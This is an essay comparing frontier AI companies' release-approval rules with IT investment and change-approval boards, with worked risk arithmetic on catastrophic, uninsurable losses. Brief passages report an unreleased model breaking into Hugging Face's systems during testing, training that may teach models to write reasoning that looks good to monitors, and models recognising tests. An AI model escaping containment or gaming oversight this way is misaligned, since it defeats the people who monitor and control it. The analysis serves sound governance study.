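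### How OpenAI's rules fared in 2026

Over the summer, OpenAI found that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability, and it paused work on the model. Another unreleased model had already broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the old one no longer fitted the systems it was building.

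Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that escaped. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what that model could do. This is a serious problem for any procedure that starts with a capability assessment, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has nothing to review if the people who write the assessment don't suspect a danger.

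OpenAI responded by pausing about two weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, and putting its largest training run on hold. It also began requiring a new form of monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and uses roughly 20% extra computing power.

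On 1 September, OpenAI reached a firmer view of Astra and, in *Path to Astra*, designated it as the company's first model at the Critical level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing the individual steps. Under the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI was still applying at that point, this highest designation meant more safeguards and a delay rather than a ban, and OpenAI later released Astra to the public.

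The pause is what the Critical rule should lead to, since the rule requires safeguards during development. As with Anthropic, though, the public record covers the outcome better than the process behind it. It does not include what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether the leadership followed its advice.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI still has a preparedness team to do the assessments. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records OpenAI's reply that it remains. The May framework lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it, so a reorganisation could alter the procedure without anyone amending the text.

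By late September OpenAI was working on new rules for training, which comes before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a full safety case. The company was still writing the framework that would codify these practices, so the decision rights described above are those of April 2025.

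### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. Its Frontier Safety Framework, in the version of February 2025, names three of them: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust and Compliance Council. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.)

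Outside the framework, the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and projects against Google's general AI principles, and the company's chief operating officer has co-chaired it. The AGI Safety Council, led by the company's co-founder Shane Legg, focuses on extreme risks from very powerful systems. It also periodically reviews how the company carries out the framework.

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels and sets alert thresholds below them as early warnings. If the biology model reached an alert threshold, staff would prepare a response plan for the councils to review and approve. If it reached a critical capability level, they would write a safety case, and the company could make the model generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance function" had found that case adequate. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended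 this kind of review to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

At least on paper, this is stronger than advice to a chief executive, because a group has to approve. But the framework joins the three councils with "and/or" and does not make clear which of them makes the final decision on a given model, whether one could overrule another, or how their members vote. The Future of Life Institute's complaint about unclear decision authority seems fair here.

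The company aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. It also publishes model cards, its equivalent of system cards, with results from its safety tests.

### Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 (separate from OpenAI's policy of the same name) is the closest to how an IT department works. Staff assess a model before and after adding safeguards, then send the results and a recommendation to the executives in charge of Microsoft's AI governance programme. Staff must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy it securely. The executives or their delegates make the final decision. The whole framework is also subject to Microsoft's ordinary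 internal audit and board oversight.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, gives the final decision to a leadership team. Research and product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed. The leadership team can then approve the release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. The framework does not name the team's members, so an outsider can't tell whether any of them works mainly on safety.

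When a model exceeds a critical capability threshold, Amazon's February 2025 framework requires the evaluation team to report it to the senior vice president in charge of its development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Including the security officer and the lawyer is sensible, since the senior vice president presumably wants the model to launch. Senior leaders review the safety evaluation as part of a go/no-go decision and approve the safeguards before deployment.

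xAI had the least to say about who decides. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 sets some numerical limits, such as the share of dangerous requests its model may answer, and the company planned to appoint "risk owners" for areas such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. It did not name a person or body that approves a release. A numerical limit is easier to check than a holistic judgement, but someone still has to decide what happens when a model misses it.

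### Who holds which decision right

Companies revise these policies often, so each row holds for the versions dated in it.

| Company and policy | Drafts the assessment | Reviews or advises | Decides | Oversees or is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal specialists | Colleagues and, usually, trusted outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, told after approval |
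| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Internal staff | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Board's Safety and Security Committee; the board can reverse a decision |
| Google DeepMind, February and September 2025 | Internal staff | No separate adviser named | One or more of three councils | AGI Safety Council reviews how the framework is working |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Internal staff | Staff who make the recommendation | Executives responsible for AI governance, or delegates | Board and internal audit |
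| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several disciplines, as needed | A leadership team | Not specified |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Evaluation team | Not specified | Senior leadership | Not specified |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not specified | Risk owners for particular dangers | Not specified | Not specified |

None of these policies requires anyone outside management to approve an ordinary release. For unusual releases, Anthropic's marginal-risk rule is the only one in the table that requires such approval. A board can always step in under its general powers, but those powers don't require the company to hold a launch until the board has voted.

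California law sets a minimum for disclosure. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. A large developer's report must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. Large developers must also regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries, which are not automatically made public, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

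### The nearest IT counterparts

Microsoft's recommendation is the closest match to a business case, because staff ask for permission and argue that the benefits exceed the remaining risk. Anthropic's Risk Report makes a similar argument, but it is supposed to consider benefits to the world rather than to the company. Neither document has to include the numerical, risk-adjusted estimate that federal law requires for an IT project. OpenAI's two reports cover capabilities and safeguards but not benefits, so they are closer to a safety case.

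OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a standing group of safety leaders that can only make recommendations. It is more like the quality assurance group that checks a project's figures for an investment review board than like an IT steering committee. A steering committee is also a standing group of senior people, but it brings business and technical managers together to settle their disputes. At OpenAI, the people who want to launch a model and the people who want to wait have to argue somewhere else, probably in front of the chief executive.

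Google DeepMind's councils most closely resemble an investment review board. Anthropic and OpenAI leave ordinary decisions to one or two people, a very small version of what Weill calls a business monarchy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is partly comparable to a federal agency's CIO, who must approve IT contracts before the agency signs them. Both are named individuals who can be asked afterwards why they agreed. However, the CIO can cite a statute to an impatient agency head, whereas the Responsible Scaling Officer has only a company policy to cite.

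The Long-Term Benefit Trust is harder to match with an equivalent in IT governance. Like the trust, OMB is outside the organisation whose decisions it oversees, but it can restrict an agency's IT money, while the trust's influence comes mainly through the directors it chooses. A bank's investment review board has no trustees overseeing it on behalf of the public.

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a counterpart to IT's post-implementation reviews. Anthropic has to reconsider whether its decisions on certain internal deployments still seem reasonable, and OpenAI has to consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. Neither company has to compare predicted benefits with actual ones, which is the main purpose of the reviews in IT.

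IT boards rank proposals against each other, but AI developers' release procedures have no equivalent step. A board that has twenty proposals and money for twelve must reject eight. A developer compares each model with a threshold, so it could release five models if all five had adequate safeguards. GAO tests whether a board is working by looking for evidence that it has declined to fund some proposals, and that test needs adapting for AI releases. The closest substitute would be a record of which releases the approvers delayed, restricted or refused, and who asked for each delay.

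IT governance has no counterpart to marginal risk either. A bank's investment review board would not approve a payments system that loses money on the grounds that other banks already run systems just as bad.

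## Have IT boards and steering committees worked?

The federal rules for investment review boards are detailed and mostly sensible, but few agencies have followed them fully. Since 2004, GAO has repeatedly checked whether agencies do what the rules require. Whether the boards improve projects is harder to determine, and there is much less research on it. Both questions matter to an AI company thinking of copying these boards, because a body that could not keep an ordinary computer project on track is a questionable choice for overseeing a frontier model.

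### Boards on paper

In its 2004 review, GAO compared 26 agencies with a list of 30 practices taken from law, White House policy and GAO's own guidance. Powner (2004), in *Information Technology Management*, told Congress that the agencies together had fewer than half of these practices fully in place. The White House was then asking for $60 billion for IT and had put projects worth $22 billion of that on a watch list because of weaknesses in areas such as performance measures or security.

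Almost all of the agencies had an investment review board, and 22 of them used set criteria to choose projects. The agencies did worse at overseeing projects once funding began. None had all the practices for this, such as rules for ending a project or early warnings of trouble. At six agencies, the board took no part in this oversight, or the agency had no record that it did. When GAO asked why practices were missing, some officials said that the CIO's post had been vacant or that someone had left a requirement out of the guide by mistake. Others could not give a reason.

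The Treasury planned to spend about $2.8 billion on IT in 2007, the third-largest sum of any civilian agency. Its handbook gave an executive board the final decision on whether to continue, change or end each major project, but according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2007), the board did not exist. The department had set one up in 2005, but it stopped functioning at the prompting of an assistant secretary who considered it inefficient. Officials proposed a replacement under the next assistant secretary, but the leadership changed again before anyone put it in place.

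GAO found that the Treasury carried out 19 of the 38 practices needed for a basic investment process, and 11 of the 27 needed to manage its projects as a portfolio. GAO's main criticism was that the Treasury had no investment board. Yet the Treasury got credit for giving the board enough staff and for defining its authority clearly. It also got credit for all six practices for collecting the investment information that the board was supposed to use. The totals alone might therefore have made the department seem closer to a working process than it was.

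Treasury kept making decisions without the board. A group of executives met only to approve the list of projects for the 2008 budget, and it did not represent the business side of the department's bureaus. The department left its 160 smaller projects, which cost about $480 million a year, to the bureaus and had no way to check how well the bureaus chose them. One of the smaller projects had recently failed.

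### The reviews nobody held

Agencies have not fully followed FITARA's more specific rules either. In November 2024, GAO reported that none of the 24 agencies it examined fully met the requirement for an annual review of the whole IT portfolio. Thirteen could not show that the CIO had conducted the review. OMB had discontinued its portfolio sessions in 2017, and 15 agencies said OMB's lack of involvement was part of the problem.

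GAO also found 17 projects that had been at high risk long enough to need the special review that FITARA requires. Agencies planned to spend $296 million on them in the 2024 fiscal year. They had reviewed nine of the 17, and none of those reviews met every legal requirement. Five agencies had reviewed none of theirs. The Department of Labor objected that the reviews took a lot of time and money and often came after the problem had happened. The objection is fair, because the requirement applies only after a project has been at high risk for a year.

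Of the nine reviewed projects, four improved to medium risk within a year, and three had been reviewed too recently to judge. The other two stayed at high risk long enough for the funding stop to apply, but OMB did not use it on either. One was a recognition system at the Department of Homeland Security, and the other kept trust accounts at the Department of the Interior.

OMB argued that the funding stop had never applied because no project met the law's criteria. It also disputed GAO's method of counting projects that met them, although GAO had followed OMB's own guidance. All ten of GAO's recommendations to OMB were still open in September 2025.

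Four of the six projects with a known outcome improved, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the reviews helped. Agencies review projects that are doing especially badly, and some of those would have recovered anyway. The risk ratings also come from the agency's own CIO, and GAO found in 2016 that CIOs at selected agencies generally rated projects as less risky than GAO did. A proper test would have compared the reviewed projects with similar ones that agencies did not review, using ratings from someone outside the agency.

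### What the reviews saved

OMB reported that the TechStat reviews it introduced in 2010 had saved almost $4 billion, with about $3 billion from sessions it led and $900 million from sessions led by agencies. GAO asked how OMB had checked these figures, but OMB provided no supporting evidence, so GAO could not validate them (*Information Technology*, 2013).

GAO also looked closely at four agencies. Two of them had reported savings totaling $23 million from three reviews, and they had documents to support nearly all of it, about $22.2 million. These savings are weak evidence about the $4 billion, which came mostly from other projects, and it would be unfair to conclude that OMB had made up the rest.

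How OMB counted savings probably matters more. The $4 billion included costs over each project's whole life, so cancelling a system could count as saving many years of spending that Congress had not yet approved. OMB later counted only near-term savings, and reported $63.5 million from agency-led reviews for December 2011 to December 2012. The two figures cover different periods and different sets of reviews, so the gap between them doesn't measure exaggeration. But a board that wants to look useful has a reason to prefer counting lifetime costs.

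TechStats rarely ended a project. Of 294 reviews led by agencies, 2% resulted in termination and 1% in a halt. Agencies reported faster delivery in 49% of cases and "improved governance" in another 42%. The latter is a disappointing outcome, because the point of governing a project better is to get a better system or spend less on a bad one. The sessions OMB led seem to have been tougher. By 2011, OMB had reported four cancellations and 11 projects reduced in scope. But by May 2013, it had held sessions on only 30 of the 162 projects then rated medium or high risk.

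The best example of TechStat working is probably its review of the National Archives' system for storing electronic records. In June 2010, people from outside the project with power over its budget held a session that led to six corrective actions, including a halt to the next development funding until the agency had finished a strategic plan. GAO estimated that completing the system as originally designed would have cost between $205 million and $405 million more than planned. The case shows that this kind of review can work, though one case can't show how often it does.

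The savings claimed for the annual portfolio reviews were no more reliable. Ten agencies reported $629 million in savings from the reviews between 2012 and 2023, but GAO found errors or missing evidence in every agency's figures. The Interior Department said it had wrongly credited the reviews with $38 million of its $91 million, and that OMB had reclassified the other $53 million as savings from the reviews. GAO's own estimate that proper reviews could save $100 million or more is not much firmer. MeriTalk's *GAO Weak Oversight Jeopardizes Federal IT Investments* reports that GAO assumed agencies might save 10% of duplicative spending and stop some bad projects, and that GAO acknowledged it could not be precise.

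### Which plan counts

An investment review board can also look successful because it has changed a programme's goals. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) covers the Department of Homeland Security's largest purchases, including Coast Guard ships as well as IT. Of the 19 programmes with department-approved goals for cost, schedule and performance, 18 were meeting their latest goals in September 2025.

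However, 15 of the 19 programmes had revised their goals, some more than once. The programmes' planned costs had risen by $11.4 billion, or 26%, and most of those with revised goals had also delayed full delivery. Some revisions are reasonable, since an agency may learn that it needs something different from what it ordered. But a success rate of 18 out of 19 means little if the department can approve a new plan whenever a programme misses the old one.

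Even this oversight was fragile. In October 2025 the department decided to dissolve the office that supervised major purchases. Three months later department officials were unsure how much oversight would continue, and in May 2026 they told GAO that at least one part of the office was back.

GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2025) repeats GAO's decades-old complaint that federal IT projects too often fail, overrun or contribute little. These results don't prove that the boards were useless, because federal projects are unusually large and nobody knows how they would have done without boards. But the results also show no obvious benefit from the Clinger-Cohen Act, which agencies have worked under since 1996.

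### Governance and profit

Research on companies is more favourable to committees, but it doesn't clearly separate cause from effect. *The Effects of MIS Steering Committees on Information Technology Management Sophistication* (Karimi and colleagues, 2000), a survey of firms, found that those with steering committees tended to have more sophisticated IT management. The survey measured how firms planned, organised and controlled IT, not whether IT projects succeeded. A firm that takes IT management seriously is also more likely to set up a steering committee, so the committee could be a result of good management rather than a cause.

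In their 2004 book *IT Governance*, Weill and Ross used Weill's research to report that firms with superior IT governance had profits at least 20% higher than firms with poor governance and the same strategy. Executives and consultants have quoted this figure ever since.

Weill scored governance by results such as cost-effective use of IT and revenue growth. A firm that was already doing well would tend to score high, so some of the link with profit is built into the measure. Profitable firms can also afford better managers and more careful procedures. The score covered the whole arrangement of decision rights, so even a true effect of 20% could not be credited to a board or committee.

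### Approving changes to software

A change advisory board decides whether a finished change to a system already in use, such as an update to a bank's payments software, may go live. This is closer to approving a model release than choosing which projects to fund is.

The best-known evidence about these boards is unfavourable. In their 2018 book *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported that approval by an outside body was correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures. It was not correlated with the share of changes that failed, according to the passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* explains that the data came from the State of DevOps reports of 2014 to 2017. These reports are based on surveys of people who work in software.

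DORA's *Streamlining change approval* summarises later work by the same research programme, now part of Google. In 2019 DORA again found no evidence that formal outside review was associated with fewer failures. It also found support for the idea that such review might do harm, because slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in larger batches, where more can go wrong. DORA recommends review by a colleague, automated tests and close monitoring instead.

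These studies can't establish that boards have no effect on failures. They compare organisations using staff surveys, and organisations don't adopt boards at random. Octopus Deploy, which strongly opposes the boards, says companies sometimes introduce them after a series of failed releases. Suppose a bank's failure rate rises from 5% to 10%, and a new board brings it back down to 5%. If a survey compared this bank with one that had stayed at 5% without a board, it would show no benefit, even though the board had halved the first bank's failures. The finding about speed is easier to believe, since waiting for a meeting takes time.

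Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), used both records and questionnaires to review technology changes at a sample of firms in 2019. Change advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes put to them, and some had not rejected any, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). The FCA questioned whether such boards provided much assurance. It suggested that they might work more like flight control, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*. That would presumably mean preventing changes from interfering with one another, which is useful but different from deciding whether each change is safe.

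A high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that a board reviews changes poorly. Out-Law reports that 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. At that rate, a board that could predict every incident would still approve about 96 of every 100 major changes. Teams may also fix or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting, and these don't appear in a count of rejections. A year without any rejections is more suspicious, especially at a large firm, but an auditor would still have to look at what the board asked people to change.

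The FCA's review also found, according to Regulation Tomorrow, that firms with longer-established governance arrangements had higher success rates. This is also a correlation, and stable firms may have both older committees and simpler systems to change. *The New Change Management*, a report by the analyst firm Forrester based on its own survey, found that effective change management was strongly correlated with keeping systems available, but that sending every change to a board was not correlated with availability, business results or fewer failures.

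These findings suggest that the mistake is sending every change to the board. Members who approve hundreds of routine updates have little time for the one that might take down the payments system, and they are too far from the code to spot most errors in it. DORA still sees a role for boards in decisions that need senior managers to weigh speed to market against risk to the business. Releasing a frontier model is much closer to that kind of decision than to a routine update. DORA's results are therefore a good reason not to put every small model update before a company's senior committee, but they offer little evidence on whether the committee should decide on a major release.

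### The worst overruns

The average IT project is a poor guide to what a board should worry about. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) compared the costs of 1,471 projects with their budgets. The average overrun was 27%, but one project in six overran by about 200% on average. On those rounded figures, the other projects must have come in slightly under budget on average, so a minority of projects accounts for the whole average overrun.

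In a larger study published in 2022, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues examined 5,392 projects and found that overruns follow a power law. Most are small, but very large ones are far more common than under the bell curve that managers tend to assume.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 projects cost at least twice their budget. If costs followed a bell curve centred on the budget, about five of the 1,000 would cost at least three times their budget. The chance that any one of them would cost five times its budget would be about one in seven million. Under a power law, the chance of a large overrun falls much more slowly:

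P(overrun > x) = 0.1 × x^(−α), for x of 1 or more

x is the overrun as a multiple of the budget, so x = 1 means the project cost twice its budget. The exponent α sets how quickly large overruns become rare. If α is 1.58, each doubling of x cuts the number of projects with overruns at least that large to a third. About 33 of the 1,000 would cost at least three times their budget, and 11 would cost at least five times. A board that assumed a bell curve would treat a fivefold cost as impossible, but it should expect one in about every 90 projects.

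Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that this happens because the parts of an IT system depend on one another. A fault in one component forces changes in others, which cause further faults. They showed in a computer simulation that such chain reactions can produce large overruns. The simulation makes the power law more plausible, though it can't prove that real projects go wrong for this reason.

An ordinary business case usually gives one figure for cost, perhaps with a margin of 10% or 20% either way, and the sponsor has no reason to dwell on the chance that the project will cost five times as much. The earlier portfolio calculation also leaves out that chance, because it capped the loss on each claims system at its $10 million budget.

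That cap holds only if someone stops paying. A system approved at $10 million can end up costing $50 million only if people keep funding it after the first $10 million is spent. GAO reported in 2010 that the Department of Veterans Affairs had spent $127 million over nine years on an outpatient scheduling system and had none of its functions working at the end. The Interior Department's oil and gas data system failed after its cost had tripled to $40 million. Losses in IT are bounded partly because an organisation can always abandon a project, but the long tail of overruns suggests that organisations often do so very late.

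### The case for boards as such

The claim that investment review boards or steering committees improve results rests on correlations, a few good cases and common sense. Nobody appears to have done the study that would settle the question. It would need similar organisations to adopt boards at different times, ideally in a random order, and outsiders to measure how their projects did.

The federal record can't show that a properly run board fails, because the federal government has hardly tried one. No agency in 2004 had the oversight practices fully in place, the Treasury's board did not exist, and OMB did not apply the funding stop. But even with a statute, a detailed guide and a persistent auditor, these agencies let their boards lapse when a post fell vacant or a new assistant secretary arrived. Because the design needs constant attention from busy executives, it should be judged on what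 happens when they don't give it that attention.

The evidence better supports the narrower idea that someone outside the project should have the power to withhold the next payment and should use it. That seems to be what helped at the National Archives, and its absence would explain much of the long tail. It doesn't require a large committee, but somebody has to notice when the review hasn't taken place. For most of the 17 high-risk federal projects, the people responsible for noticing were the same people who had skipped or mishandled the review.

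## Can an investment test handle a catastrophic loss?

An AI company could set up exactly the investment review board that GAO describes, with honest figures, outside checks and timely reviews, and the board could still approve a release that people outside the company would want it to refuse. The fault would be in the investment test, which compares the company's expected gain with its expected loss. This test suits a bank's payments system because of conditions that a frontier release can break: the loss has a ceiling and falls on the bank, failures of different projects are mostly unconnected, and managers can estimate the odds and stop if their estimates turn out to be wrong.

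### One release, two sums

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company expects to earn $500 million by releasing a model. With probability p, the model helps someone do $1 trillion of harm. The company can lose at most $100 billion, because that is all it has.

The company's expected result is $500 million − p × $100 billion, which is positive if p is below 0.5%. When everyone's losses are included, the expected result is $500 million − p × $1 trillion, which is negative if p is above 0.05%.

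| Probability of harm (p) | Company's expected result | Everyone's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | +$490 million | +$400 million |
| 0.05% | +$450 million | $0 |
| 0.2% | +$300 million | −$1.5 billion |
| 0.5% | $0 | −$4.5 billion |
| 1% | −$500 million | −$9.5 billion |

Between 0.05% and 0.5%, a board that follows its business case approves a release that society would refuse. This can happen even when every board member is careful and honest, because the business case is accurate about the company's own gains and losses.

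The gap is tenfold because the harm is ten times what the company can lose. The gap would be much wider for a start-up with only $1 billion to lose, which would calculate that release is worthwhile at any p up to 50%.

Companies with more to lose should be more careful, and some AI companies are now very valuable. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that Anthropic's public offering in November valued it at $1.5 trillion. Shareholders with that much to lose should refuse the hypothetical release if the chance of catastrophe is above about 0.03%. That limit is stricter than society's, so the problem could disappear for a harm of $1 trillion.

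A larger harm, such as $15 trillion, would restore the tenfold gap. Anthropic's policy covers new biological weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. The shareholders' loss also depends on someone tracing the harm to the company's model, which may be difficult if the attacker used several models or died in the attack.

### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call a party judgment-proof if it can't pay everything a court might order it to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because either would take everything. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses because the utility itself can lose at most $100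 million.

In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss. Society wants the party to choose the x that minimises

x + p(x) × L

A party that is neutral about risk and has assets y, smaller than L, will instead minimise

x + p(x) × y

As a result, the party takes on activities whose benefits don't justify their full expected harm, as in the table. It also takes too little care over activities that are worthwhile.

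Suppose the invented release carries a risk of only 0.04%, so that both sums favour it. Further testing and repairs would cut the risk to 0.01% at a cost of $100 million. The work would lower the total expected loss by $300 million, so it is well worth doing. But it would lower the company's expected loss by only $30 million, so a board that follows the business case will skip it.

The company's decision depends somewhat on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take proper care. If the extra work cost $35 million, a strictly liable company would still skip it, because the work would save it only $30 million. Under negligence, the work would free the company from all liability and save it $40 million, so the company would do it. Shavell finds the problem less severe under negligence for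 this reason, although a party with few enough assets will be negligent anyway. To apply the negligence rule, courts also need to know what proper care is, and there is no settled standard for frontier models yet.

In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) argues that complying with a federal safety regime should not by itself protect a developer from liability under state law. That is to its credit, but liability can influence a company only up to the value of what it can lose.

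Compulsory insurance is the most interesting of Shavell's remedies because it would include outsiders' losses in the business case. At a risk of 0.2%, a fair premium for $1 trillion of cover would be $2 billion, four times what the release would earn, so the company would cancel the release. The company wouldn't buy such a policy voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses it would otherwise never bear.

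An insurer would need $1 trillion to avoid being judgment-proof itself, and one that large would be hard to find. Insurance can also make a company more careless if the insurer can't observe its precautions. In Shavell's example, a utility worth $200 million has to carry a $1 billion policy, and may then cut back on inspections and training because the insurer will pay for an accident. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also finds that insurance requirements tend to improve care only where insurers can observe it. To observe the precautions taken with frontier models, an insurer would need nearly the same access as the company's own safety staff.

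Shavell's other remedies have drawbacks too. A minimum asset requirement would exclude small firms that could pay for the expected harm of an activity but not for its worst outcome. Direct regulation is only as good as the regulator's rules, and a company that follows them still doesn't pay for the harm that remains. The threat of prison might influence executives when the threat of losing the company's assets does not, but criminal punishment is costly to society.

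People outside the company also have no say in whether it takes the risk, while investors who dislike the risk can put their money elsewhere. The Associated Press's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's warning to investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

### A loss without a ceiling

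The example still caps the harm at $1 trillion. Suppose that, besides a 0.1% chance of $1 trillion of harm, there is a 0.01% chance of $10 trillion and a 0.001% chance of $100 trillion. Each adds $1 billion to society's expected loss. An analyst who considers only the first reports $1 billion, and one who considers all three reports $3 billion. If the pattern continues, the total keeps growing until the analyst stops adding larger losses.

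Including the worst outcomes raises the company's own expected loss from $100 million to $111 million. They therefore hardly affect its business case, although they account for two-thirds of the expected harm to everyone. IT cost overruns also have a long tail, but an organisation can limit its loss by refusing to pay any more.

### Fifty releases

A board that funds 20 independent IT projects is safer than one that funds a single project, because the successes pay for the failures. Catastrophic risks don't cancel out in this way. If each release has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 releases is

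1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%

Each of those 50 approvals could look reasonable by itself. Yet the releases would earn $25 billion in total, and covering one loss of $1 trillion would take the revenue from 2,000 such releases. To keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1% over 50 releases, the company would have to limit the risk from each one to about 0.02%.

Real releases are not independent, because a company uses the same tests and safeguards for many models. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on Anthropic's August 2026 report, describes a recurring fault that exposed models' written reasoning to the process that scored them during training. It affected 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, and between those figures for several other models. Such scoring can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning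 less useful for detecting signs of trouble. The same kind of fault thus weakened the safety evidence for several releases, and Anthropic found more sources of it after believing it had removed almost all of them.

Dependence between releases can lower the total risk or raise it. If one catastrophe is about as bad as several, 50 releases that all fail together are less dangerous than 50 that fail separately, because there is only one chance of disaster. But if a faulty test makes the company underestimate every risk tenfold, a release it rates at a 0.1% chance of catastrophe really has a 1% chance. Over 50 otherwise independent releases, the total would be about 39%, and the company would still believe it was about 5%.

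### Odds that nobody knows

All these sums require a value for p. According to thezvi, the August report divides a catastrophe from a new biological weapon into three steps. Anthropic estimates a 1% to 10% chance that any one threat actor makes an attempt, and a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds. If it succeeds, Anthropic estimates a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident.

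Multiplying the low ends gives one in 200,000 for each actor, and multiplying the high ends gives one in 500. With ten such actors, the range would be one in 20,000 to one in 50. These match the lowest and highest estimates per decade that thezvi mentions from the report, and thezvi thinks even the highest may be too low.

These are odds for the world over a decade, not for one company's release. But suppose a board were equally uncertain about the invented release, and was 90% confident that p was one in 20,000 and 10% confident that it was one in 50. The board should use the weighted average, which is about 0.2%. Everyone's expected result is then a loss of $1.5 billion, even though the board is 90% sure that the release is safe enough. Nearly all of the 0.2% comes from the one-in-50 estimate, which the board thinks is probably wrong, so a chairman who asks staff for their single best estimate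 will get a figure that is much too low.

Better tests would narrow the range, but models are becoming too capable for the tests to measure. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* looked at how Anthropic judged in February whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Their opinions are useful, but a survey of 16 people can't distinguish a risk of 0.05% from one of 0.5%.

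A long safety record is less reassuring for a new model than for a new payments system. Anthropic's August report lists, among other limitations, that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

### No second try

An IT board can tolerate a bad decision because losses build gradually and it can stop funding the project at the next gate review. But a company that releases a frontier model may learn of its mistake only after the harm is done.

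The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms, which roughly 50,000 people could use. thezvi traces the problem to a label that marked the traffic as internal. Anthropic's main concern, which seems right, was that similar mistakes might exist elsewhere. If a safeguard can stay off for most of a year before anyone corrects it, a company has little chance of correcting a bad approval in time.

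When a decision is hard to reverse, waiting for information has a value that a simple investment test omits. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the invented model is dangerous. If it is, it has a 2% chance of causing the $1 trillion harm; otherwise it is harmless. The overall probability of the harm, p, is then 0.2%. Three months of study would reveal whether the model is dangerous, but would lose $200 million in sales.

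If the company waits, it has a 90% chance of earning the remaining $300 million and a 10% chance of cancelling the release, which is an expected gain of $270 million both for the company and for everyone. Releasing at once gives the company $300 million, so its business case slightly favours going ahead. It should wait for everyone else's sake, because an immediate release has an expected cost of $1.5 billion. If the study cost only $100 million in sales, the company would gain by waiting too. An investment test can therefore support caution, provided that the board compares "release now" with both "release later" and "never release".

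### Limits that benefits cannot buy out

Hazardous industries often use a different rule. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, divides risks into three bands. It treats risks in the top band as intolerable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to accept them. In the middle band, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Risks in the bottom band are low enough that the regulator usually asks for nothing further.

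The UK's Health and Safety Executive considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it exceeds about one in 5,000 a year for a single major industrial site or activity. Such an accident is close in scale to the incidents in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

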